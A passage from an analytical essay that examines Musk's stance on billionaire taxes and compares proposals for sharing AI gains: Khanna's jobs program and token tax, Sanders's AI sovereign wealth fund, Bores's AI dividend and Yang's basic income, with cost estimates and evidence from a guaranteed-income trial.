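Musk's record supports the claim that he resists such taxes. In October 2021, Democrats were drafting a tax on billionaires' yearly gains that could have cost him up to $50 billion over five years. Musk warned that "they run out of other people's money and then they come for you", as quoted in *Elon Musk says he will pay more taxes than any other American* (Hou, 2021). He was objecting to taxes on billionaires in general, arguing that they spread to everyone else.

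That December, after Warren accused Musk of "freeloading off everyone else", he replied, "I will pay more taxes than any American in history this year". He was probably right, as estimates of his 2021 bill ranged from $7.6 billion to $15 billion. Warren also had a point, because he had paid no federal income tax for 2018 and less than $70,000 in each of 2015 and 2017.

Musk took no cash salary and the law does not tax unsold shares, so in most years he had little income to tax. In late 2021 he sold almost $13 billion of Tesla stock. He also exercised stock options that would expire the next year, which created taxable income.

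Musk's fortune was then about $251 billion, so the estimates of his record tax bill come to between 3% and 6% of it. That is roughly the share of his wealth that the billionaire tax would take every year. He deserves credit for the size of the bill, but he owed it under existing law, so paying it doesn't show that he would accept a higher tax.

Sergey Brin has fought harder, spending $102 million to oppose California's one-time billionaire tax. Khanna wrote in August that Brin was worth $240 billion and would still have $228 billion after paying it. Khanna meant to show how little Brin would miss the money, but $12 billion was at stake, which explains why Brin spent so much. Raising the chance of defeating the measure by one percentage point was worth $120 million to him, more than he spent. His spending is evidence about how billionaires respond to taxes, but it doesn't show whether rich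 supporters of universal income would pay for it.

The economist Ioana Marinescu, who has studied basic income as a response to AI, worries that resistance to paying for it will grow. Rogelberg quotes her fear that people who benefit from AI will later ask, "why do we have to pay for all these people's problems?" She added that nobody yet knows exactly who will win and lose. Musk already knows he has won, but a programmer or a small investor could still end up on either side, so if Marinescu is right, it would be easier to agree on a tax now than later.

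### What the debt remark leaves unanswered

Musk's best-known argument about taxing billionaires is that it would raise too little. In 2023 he wrote that even a 100% tax on every American billionaire "barely makes a dent in the national debt". *Fortune* revived the remark in March 2026, after Sanders and Khanna introduced their bill. In an August update, Gioino put the debt at $40 trillion.

The arithmetic is sound, but it answers a different question. The billionaire tax would bring in $368.5 billion in its first year by the sponsors' estimate, or a little under 1% of the debt. A family with a $400,000 mortgage and an extra $4,000 a year is in about the same position. The extra money will not pay off the house, but it can pay for a child's braces. To show that the tax cannot fund the $3,000 payments, Musk would have to compare its revenue with the cost of the payments. (That comparison does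 cause trouble for the sponsors in the first year.)

Interest on the debt already costs the government nearly $1 trillion a year, which could be an argument for dealing with the debt before Congress promises anyone new money. Musk can hardly use this argument against Khanna, because Musk's own plan would send far larger checks to far more people.

His remark works better as an objection to paying for a true universal income with taxes on billionaires alone. If the government took everything they own and sold it for its full value of $8.2 trillion, it could pay every American $1,000 a month for about two years. The 5% tax would raise only about a tenth of the yearly cost, so most of the money would have to come from other people even if every billionaire paid willingly.

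That weakens the claim that the taxes must fall mainly on those who gain most from AI, at least if that group means only billionaires. A rich supporter could oppose a wealth tax and still accept a higher income tax, or a value-added tax that everyone pays. Opposing one tax is therefore little evidence that he is insincere, unless he also opposes every other tax that would cost him anything and offers no other way to fund the income.

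Musk proposes funding the checks by creating money rather than raising taxes. This would not cause inflation if output grew fast enough. The growth required is far beyond what most economists expect, but someone who believes it will happen can support the checks and oppose the tax without hypocrisy.

The idea that the government can safely create money for the checks fits badly with the rest of what Musk wrote in 2023, that "the government will be forced to tax everyone to pay the debt". A government that can safely create trillions of dollars for checks could also create them to repay its lenders, without taxing anyone. Perhaps Musk changed his mind as AI improved. By late 2025 he was saying that AI and robots would solve the debt problem.

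### If money is about to stop mattering

In June, Musk told Peter Diamandis that money "will stop being relevant at some point in the future". When Diamandis asked whether money was going to lose its value just as Musk became a multi-trillionaire, Musk replied, "Yeah, pretty much." According to IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Challenges Elon Musk's 'Money Won't Matter' Claim* (2026), Sanders urged Musk in late July to support the 5% tax if he believed that money would be obsolete by 2036.

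This is a harder challenge than Khanna's, because Musk can't answer it by saying that the checks need no tax. Ten yearly payments of 5% would leave him with about 60% of the fortune he would otherwise have in 2036. Musk forecasts that money will soon stop mattering, and if it has by then, he loses nothing by giving up the other 40%. The tax would give that money to people while they still need it. Musk expects a "bumpy road" before abundance arrives, and a call center worker who loses her job in 2028 still has to pay rent that year.

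Musk could answer that his shares are worth more to him than the money he would get by selling them. He described his fortune to Diamandis as "some percentage ownership in companies that I built" and said it was not "sitting in the bank account". Shares usually carry votes, so selling them to pay the tax would gradually reduce his control over the companies that build the rockets, robots and AI models. He may believe that other owners would run them worse and delay the abundance that would make everyone rich.

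That would be a coherent reason to oppose the tax. It would also mean he was defending his power over the companies rather than his spending money. People who will live with the robots also have an interest in who controls them. Sanders raised this issue in the same dispute by demanding public ownership in technology ventures.

### The quarrel in June

Musk became the world's first trillionaire on June 12, 2026, when SpaceX went public. The shares opened at $150, which added about $180 billion to his wealth in a day and took it above $1.1 trillion, according to Rogelberg. A 5% tax on the new total would have been about $55 billion, less than a third of that day's gain. The listing also weakened two practical objections to taxing him, because the IRS could now look up the market price of a large part of his fortune, and he would eventually be able to sell SpaceX shares on the open market.

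Ten days later, Musk responded to a clip in which Khanna said that a "5% tax one time on Elon Musk" could give every family in America child care at $10 a day. "He's such an evil liar," Musk wrote, according to 2paragraphs, without saying what was false about the claim.

Khanna's numbers do not work. Child care in the United States costs very roughly $13,000 a year for one young child. At $10 a day, a family using it on 260 weekdays would pay $2,600, and the government would have to cover the other $10,400:

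$55 billion ÷ $10,400 ≈ 5.3 million children

The country has about 18 million children under five. One year of the program would cost around $94 billion if half of them used it and about $187 billion if all of them did. These sums also assume that the price of care stays the same, but it would probably rise at first, since cheaper care would attract more families than existing centers have room for.

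Khanna's own bill sets aside $700 billion over ten years, or $70 billion a year, to limit child care costs to 7% of a family's income. Musk's $55 billion would pay for a little over nine months of that. The $10-a-day program Khanna described would probably cost more than the one in his bill, because most parents would pay less under it. A family with one child in full-time care and an income above about $37,000 would pay less at $10 a day than under the 7% limit.

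The biggest problem with Khanna's claim is the phrase "one time", because parents need child care every year and the money would run out before the first year ended. A yearly tax on Musk could pay for a sizable part of the program. A yearly tax on all billionaires could pay for all of it, though the bill already allocates most of that revenue to other things. Khanna exaggerated, but giving a wrong figure in an interview doesn't prove that he lied.

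The same day, Musk wrote that it was time to sue "this liar", in a dispute unrelated to child care or the billionaire tax. Raw Story's *'Time to sue this liar'* (2026) reports that the threat came after Khanna spoke on the podcast *I've Had It* about deaths that could result from DOGE's cuts to foreign aid. Khanna had cited a study in *The Lancet* that projected millions of deaths, and he later acknowledged that it modeled possible deaths rather than counting actual ones. Musk maintained that nobody had died because of the cuts.

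Khanna told Krugman on June 26 that Musk had also threatened to have him jailed, but had not yet sued. According to Khanna, Musk was angry partly because Khanna had said the House Oversight Committee would call Musk to testify if Democrats won the House. Because the two disputes were running on the same day, Musk's "evil liar" remark is poor evidence of what he thinks about the tax, and his remarks from 2021 and 2023 are much clearer.

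### Asking Khanna to pay first

Khanna's opponents challenged him to pay voluntarily. On June 19, Grover Norquist, who leads the anti-tax group Americans for Tax Reform, sent him a letter urging him to give the federal government 5% of his reported net worth of $232.7 million, or $11,635,000. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Norquist enclosed an addressed envelope and noted that the Treasury has accepted voluntary payments since 1843. Norquist called it "obscene for rich congressmen to demand such sacrifice from others" without setting an example. The investor David Friedberg also told Khanna to pay 5% voluntarily.

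Khanna's fortune is far below the $1 billion at which either the federal tax or California's would have started, so Norquist was asking him for money that his own proposals would not have required him to pay. It also isn't clear that he could pay it, because he says his household's only investments are in a trust that his wife's parents set up before the marriage and an independent trustee manages.

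Even if he were a billionaire with full control of his money, he could refuse to pay alone and still sincerely support the tax. The average American billionaire has a fortune of $8.7 billion. If she alone gave 5% of it, or $435 million, to fund equal checks for 340 million people, each person would get $1.28. If a law made all 938 billionaires pay 5% and none avoided it, each person would get about $1,200. Her own cost is the same in both cases, so she can reasonably agree to pay on condition that the others do.

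Norquist could fairly reply that Khanna's $11.6 million, though negligible in the federal budget, would pay $3,000 each to almost 3,900 people, and would help them however small a share of the population they were. Keeping his money would be hypocritical if Khanna believed that every rich person has a duty to give money away whatever others do. His description of wealth inequality as "the moral failure of our time" could mean something like that, but he has mostly argued about what the law should require. A person can consistently want stricter rules for everyone without following them alone. For example, a factory owner may support a limit on pollution and still not install expensive filters while her competitors go without.

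The same defense applies to Musk. His $55 billion could pay about 4.6 million people $1,000 a month for a year, but not offering it doesn't prove that he would dislike a national program. Khanna also asked whether he would pay a tax that other billionaires would have to pay too, not whether he would give the money away.

A better test is whether each man would support a law that cost him money. Khanna's bill would cost his household nothing, but in July he said that a wealth tax should start at $50 million. At the 2% rate in Warren's plan, his family would owe about $3.7 million a year on its wealth above that line, if the trust's assets counted as the household's. In June he told a critic that successful people, "including my family", should support the country that made their success possible.

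Musk's preferred method, creating the money, could fail if Congress refused or if prices started to rise after the first checks went out. He would then have to choose between a tax, smaller checks and no checks at all. His reply to The Economist in July, that he already paid a lot, suggests he would not choose the tax.

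## Checks, jobs or public shares in AI companies

In April Khanna asked Musk to help pay for checks to working families, but Khanna would rather offer people work. Three days before the exchange, he had proposed a federal jobs program called Work for America. In June he told Krugman that he was not "for just taxing and giving everyone a check and saying work doesn't matter". In November, when he set out his agenda in *America's Next New Deal* (2026), he still promoted the billionaire tax but did not mention the $3,000 payment.

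Other progressives share Khanna's aim of spreading the gains from AI but would do it differently. Sanders wants the public to own half of the large AI companies, and supporters of basic income want to give people money and let them decide what to do with it.

### Khanna's jobs program

Work for America would hire people leaving high school, trade school or college to teach, look after children, open parks or improve government services. Khanna modeled it on the Works Progress Administration (WPA), which employed about 8.5 million people between 1935 and 1943. He told Krugman that Work for America would cost about $50 billion a year. In August, *Rep. Khanna's 14-Point Plan for America* (Khanna, 2026) proposed one million jobs at $60,000 each, or $60 billion a year in pay alone. Health insurance at $8,000 per worker would add $8 billion, and the program would also need supervisors, tools and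 buildings.

In April Khanna had promised a chance to "every young person, out of high school or college". Nearly 4 million Americans finish high school each year, so a million jobs would cover about a quarter of one year's graduates. The program would be far too small for mass unemployment. If the unemployment rate rose from its spring 2026 level of 4.3% to 10%, almost 10 million more people would be looking for work. Hiring all of them at $60,000 would cost nearly $600 billion a year, well above what the sponsors expect the billionaire tax to raise at first.

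Khanna acknowledges that critics of the WPA called some of its jobs "boondoggles", meaning they served no purpose. He thinks there is plenty of useful work, especially in child care and home care. But the program's $60,000 salary is about twice what a typical child care worker earns, so some of its recruits might come from existing day care centers. His wider plan would raise child care pay to at least $25 an hour, or $52,000 a year for full-time work, which would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

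### When software costs less than a worker

Khanna also wants to tax "agentic AI" (software that carries out tasks largely on its own) more than human workers. He credits the idea to Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and argues that payroll tax and health insurance make people artificially expensive to employ.

Suppose a company pays a customer support worker $50,000 a year, and an AI service could do the same work for $55,000:

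| Yearly cost to the company | Worker | AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Salary or fee | $50,000 | $55,000 |
| Employer's payroll tax (7.65%) | $3,825 | $0 |
| Health insurance | $8,000 | $0 |
| **Total** | **$61,825** | **$55,000** |

The worker's salary is $5,000 below the software's fee, but the software saves the company $6,825 overall. A 7.65% tax on the fee, matching the employer's payroll tax, would still leave the software cheaper. To save her job in this example, Congress would have to tax the fee at more than 12.4%. Khanna has called for taxing AI "more than" workers, for "neutralizing" the tax code and for taxing AI "at least as much as workers".

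Her health insurance is part of her compensation, not a tax, but it still affects the company's choice. Under Medicare for All, which Khanna supports, the company would no longer buy her insurance. Employing her would then cost $53,825, and she would keep her job without any tax on AI, unless Congress raised the payroll tax to pay for the program.

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, compared taxes on labor and capital across the economy. According to Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers*, they put the effective rate at about 25% for labor and, over the past 20 years, about 5% for equipment, software and buildings. Companies can often deduct the full cost of a machine from taxable profits immediately, even if they will use it for years. They can deduct wages too, so deductions alone do not explain the gap. Brookings'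 *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation?* describes limiting the immediate deduction for machines as one of the main remedies in the paper.

Acemoglu and his co-authors estimate that modest tax reforms could raise employment by 1.14 to 1.96%, or roughly 2 to 3 million jobs today. They also see a case for an extra tax on automation that eliminates jobs but barely improves productivity, such as self-checkout machines. The Tax Foundation objects that this argument leaves out any useful work the displaced cashiers do instead.

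Khanna's tax on AI use would be much less targeted, because it would also apply to a company that uses AI to discover drugs. It would save jobs mainly where people and software cost nearly the same. In the example, if the AI service cost only $5,000, the company would still save money by using it after a 1,000% tax.

### What an AI token tax could raise

Khanna would pay for the jobs with an AI token tax, a tax on the units of text that AI models process. Rep. Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, pointed out in The American Prospect that AI companies already count tokens to bill their largest customers. Khanna told Krugman that the tax would discourage automation and raise money. It would do both to some extent, but a company that keeps a worker because of the tax buys fewer tokens and so pays less tax.

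Khanna gave Krugman no tax rate, but Casar's bill, the AI Tax and Work Protection Act of August 2026, specifies one. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is more. The rates would rise if unemployment went above 5%. The money would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would fund jobs in housing, infrastructure and care through grants to states, cities, unions and nonprofits.

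A 3% token tax would pay for Khanna's million jobs only if AI companies took in $2 trillion a year, many times their current revenue. At 10%, a rate that DuckDuckGo's founder, Gabriel Weinberg, said his company would be willing to pay on its token use, they would need to take in $600 billion. So for now the tax could support only a small program, and Khanna would need other money to start a large one. In an earlier opinion article, he proposed funding the program with a wealth tax as well.

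Falling prices make a token tax harder to design. The AI Daily Brief reports that token prices have fallen about 200-fold a year. Suppose Congress charged $1 per million tokens when they cost $10. A year later, at that rate, they would cost 5 cents, and the tax would be 20 times the price. A tax of 10% of the price would avoid this, but revenue would fall unless use grew 200-fold.

The newsletter also warns that American companies would switch to foreign providers. Congress could respond by taxing the customer. Casar's bill would already do so when a company reduces its workforce costs by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). Khanna's article proposed taxing only business AI "that displaces labor". That would spare the drug company, but officials would have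 to decide which layoffs AI had caused.

In November Khanna called for an outright ban on replacing some workers with AI, including truck drivers and people in hospitality or customer support. A ban would protect support workers however cheap the software became. But it would raise no money for the jobs program, and customers would keep paying for the more expensive service.

### Half of every large AI company

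Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which he released on June 18, would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of large AI companies, paid in shares instead of cash. A public fund would hold the shares and pay out 5% of their value each year. The bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, quotes Musk's April post about universal high income to support the idea, although Musk had said nothing about giving up shares.

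The tax would cover companies with at least $200 million a year in sales from AI services, data centers, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. If Tesla sold enough of its Optimus robots, that part of the company would qualify. Companies that also have other businesses would have to separate them from the AI business within 90 days. That could be very difficult for a company like Google, which uses AI throughout its search engine.

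To give the public half of a company with 100 million shares, the company could issue another 100 million to a public fund. A founder who owned 10% would then own 5%, while the company would keep all its cash and equipment. Employees and pension funds that hold the stock would also lose half their stake, whereas the billionaire tax would fall on fewer than a thousand people. The public fund would also get half of any shares issued later, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). Otherwise the company could dilute the public's stake by issuing stock to everyone else.

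Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* promises a first payment of more than $1,000 per person:

$7 trillion × 5% ÷ 340 million people ≈ $1,030 a year

That assumes the government spends none of the money on health care, education or housing, although the bill also allows those uses. The fund would have to hold about $82 trillion to pay everyone $1,000 a month.

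Fast-growing companies often pay little or nothing in dividends, so the fund would probably have to sell shares to raise cash. The LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* argues the fund could do this regularly without losing its influence. But if it sold 5% of its shares every year, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% in a decade. If share prices also stayed flat, the yearly payment would drop to about $620 per person. Sanders's office says the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. People who relied on the payment would still get less.

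Sanders also wants the public to have a say in how companies develop AI. The president would nominate seven commissioners from a list provided by Congress, and they would vote the fund's shares and could block decisions they considered harmful. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute objects that the government cannot be a neutral regulator of companies it partly owns. DeHaven also argues that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources they already owned or controlled, Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. Sanders answers that companies built AI from humanity's collective knowledge, so the public has a claim to it too.

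The bill calls the levy an excise tax, which Congress does not have to apportion among the states. Shareholders would probably argue that it is a tax on property, or a seizure for which the government must compensate them. The bill had no number when Sanders released the text. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) considered it unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress.

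Giving the public a stake in AI companies has some support in the industry. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund, and Osmonbekov reports that Altman met Sanders in June and agreed that the public should have a stake in AI companies. Altman has also suggested "universal basic compute", which would give people access to AI's productive power instead of a fixed payment, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks*.

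### Payments that start only if jobs disappear

Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who was running for Congress, announced an "AI Dividend" on April 20, a few days after Musk's post. In Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026), he compared it to fire insurance, which people buy without expecting their house to burn down.

In *AI Is Moving Fast*, Bores lists three possible triggers for the program: a sustained fall in the share of people working or looking for work, falling pay in affected industries, or a rapid rise in productivity without matching job growth. Once the economy crossed these thresholds, the program would pay Americans directly and fund training, education and the oversight of AI. He does not specify an amount.

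Part of the money would come from a token tax and from smaller write-offs for AI investments that reduce work. The government would also receive warrants in leading AI companies, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. Suppose a company's shares trade at $100 and a warrant lets the government buy one for $300. If the company replaces so much labor that its shares reach $1,000, the warrant is worth $700. If they never pass $300, the warrant is worthless and the other shareholders lose nothing. This makes Bores's plan much easier on investors than Sanders's, which would take half the stock whether or not AI replaced anyone.

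Automatic triggers would start payments in a crisis without waiting for Congress to agree, but choosing them is difficult. The share of American adults in the labor force fell from about 67% in 2000 to about 62% in the mid-2020s, largely because the population aged. A careless rule based on that decline might have started payments long before ChatGPT existed, while a stricter one might not start them until people had been out of work for a year.

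Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher on June 23. The Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026) reported that Bores had 35% to Lasher's 39%, with 85% of the vote counted.

### The case for cash

Supporters of basic income would start payments without waiting for a trigger. In his 2020 campaign, Andrew Yang proposed paying every adult $1,000 a month, mainly through a 10% value-added tax, a kind of sales tax that companies pay at each stage of production. If companies passed the whole tax on to customers, someone who spent $30,000 a year on taxed goods would pay about $3,000 in tax and gain $9,000 overall. Someone who spent $120,000 would break even.

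Widerquist thinks Musk is wrong to treat unemployment as the main problem. He writes that automation has advanced for half a century, yet unemployment is no higher than in the 1960s. In his view, the harm has come from low wages and insecure jobs, so he wants a basic income now, whether or not robots ever take most of the work.

The pilot bills in Congress are far more limited. The 2023 version of Watson Coleman's bill would enroll 20,000 people for three years and pay half of them enough each month to rent a two-bedroom home in their area. Omar's 2021 bill offered $2.5 billion in grants for local programs. Neither bill would support people through a wave of layoffs, but both could show how people respond to regular payments before the government commits trillions of dollars.

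In an interview that Common Dreams (2026) reported on September 6, Casar said Silicon Valley wanted to give people "a little bit of UBI" so that they would put up with high unemployment. He conceded that it could be good for everyone to get some money or work fewer hours, but called it "completely dystopic" to head for 10 or 20% unemployment "just so these guys can be super rich".

His fear is plausible. Voters who receive a check may put less pressure on Congress to prevent layoffs, and people who depend on it lose the bargaining power that comes from doing work an employer needs. But the argument applies to any policy that makes unemployment less painful, including unemployment insurance, which few progressives would abolish to keep pressure on Congress.

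Supporters of cash also reply that it leaves people free to choose. Widerquist has long said that basic income gives people the power to say no to a bad job. Under Khanna's program, a mother could earn $60,000 by looking after other people's children but nothing by staying home with her own. A basic income would let her do either. Khanna seems to recognize the problem, since his August plan includes a stipend for stay-at-home parents.

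Cash cannot replace everything people get from a job, though. A laid-off worker may want colleagues, training and a reason to get up in the morning, and $1,000 a month will not necessarily help her find them. That amount is also much less than most full-time workers earn.

### Evidence on jobs and on cash

The job market of early 2026 did not look like the one Musk predicted. In April, Bourne told Semafor that overall unemployment was 4.3% and that early research by the AI company Anthropic had found no rise in unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI, but slower hiring of younger workers. Angelo (2026), in *Ro Khanna blames ‘clueless’ boomers for Gen Z booing AI*, reported that youth unemployment was 7.6% in April, down from a peak of 9.2% the year before.

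Slower hiring can do a lot of harm before it affects the unemployment rate, because a graduate who stays in school or takes a job in a café does not count as unemployed. Khanna told Krugman that Stanford students used to expect 10 or 15 job offers before graduating and now struggle to find a good one. The Tax Foundation sees only a weak case that AI is the main cause, and cites Yale Budget Lab research that finds workforce changes similar to those after earlier technologies. In late May, even Altman said the "jobs apocalypse" he had feared looked less likely, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes*.

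All of this evidence is from the first half of the year or earlier, and AI models have improved a great deal since then. It is a good reason not to assume that mass unemployment has begun, but it is weak evidence about employment in 2028.

The evidence on how people respond to cash is better. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), by the economist Eva Vivalt and colleagues, describes a trial that Altman backed. In the trial, 1,000 low-income adults received $1,000 a month for three years, and a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. The researchers assigned participants at random, so they could attribute later differences between the groups to the money.

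Recipients worked 1.3 to 1.4 hours less per week than the control group, and the share who were working or looking for work was 2 percentage points lower. They received $11,400 a year more in payments than the control group, but their other income was about $1,500 a year lower, a loss of about $13 for every $100 in extra payments. They spent much of the additional free time on leisure, and the researchers found no improvement in the quality of their jobs.

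These results partly support critics who say checks discourage work, but the effect was moderate, and most recipients did not stop working. More leisure is not necessarily bad, especially if AI leaves less work to do. But recipients knew the money would end after three years, and people might quit more readily if they expected it for life. The trial also took place in an economy with jobs available, so it did not test how people would live on $1,000 a month if there were none.

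### How the proposals compare

| | Khanna's jobs program | Sanders's fund | Bores's AI Dividend | Yang's basic income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount per person | $60,000 a year for one million workers | About $1,030 a year at first | Not specified | $12,000 a year per adult |
| Speed | Probably months to set up | Tax due after 90 days, payments later | Waits for a trigger | Probably weeks, once the law and funding are in place |
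| Dependence on AI companies | High, if a token tax pays for it | Almost total, through share prices | High, through AI use and share prices | Low |
| If mass job loss does not come | Public jobs continue, if other money is available | Payments continue while the shares hold their value | No payments | Payments continue |

A jobs program can start quickly. In the winter of 1933–34, the Civil Works Administration, a forerunner of the WPA, put about 4 million people to work in roughly two months. But much of the work was construction and repair, and training people to teach children or care for the sick would take longer.

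If someone lost a $50,000 job, one of the million jobs in Khanna's program would more than replace her pay, but he designed the program mainly for young people starting out. Yang's dividend would replace about a quarter of her pay and Sanders's about 2%. Each dividend would pay her the same amount as people who still had jobs.

The case for linking the money to AI companies is that they should be able to pay more as they replace more workers, but AI could destroy jobs without making its developers rich. If competition keeps AI cheap, most of the gain will go to the companies that use it and to their customers. A token tax would then raise little, and Bores's warrants might be worthless, just when many people needed help. Yang's tax would still collect money whenever people bought things, and the billionaire tax would reach the richest owners of any company that had profited.

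Congress could also rely on existing taxes. Iselin and Nunn (2026) estimate in *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* that rapid AI growth could add up to $216 billion to federal revenue by 2030. That would pay for Khanna's million jobs more than three times over, but it would give each American only about $53 a month. They warn that the gain could be smaller if income shifts from wages to more lightly taxed capital. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI* cites a much worse scenario from the Windfall Trust, in which job losses cut tax revenue in developed countries by 15%, leaving less money for jobs or checks when the most people would need them.
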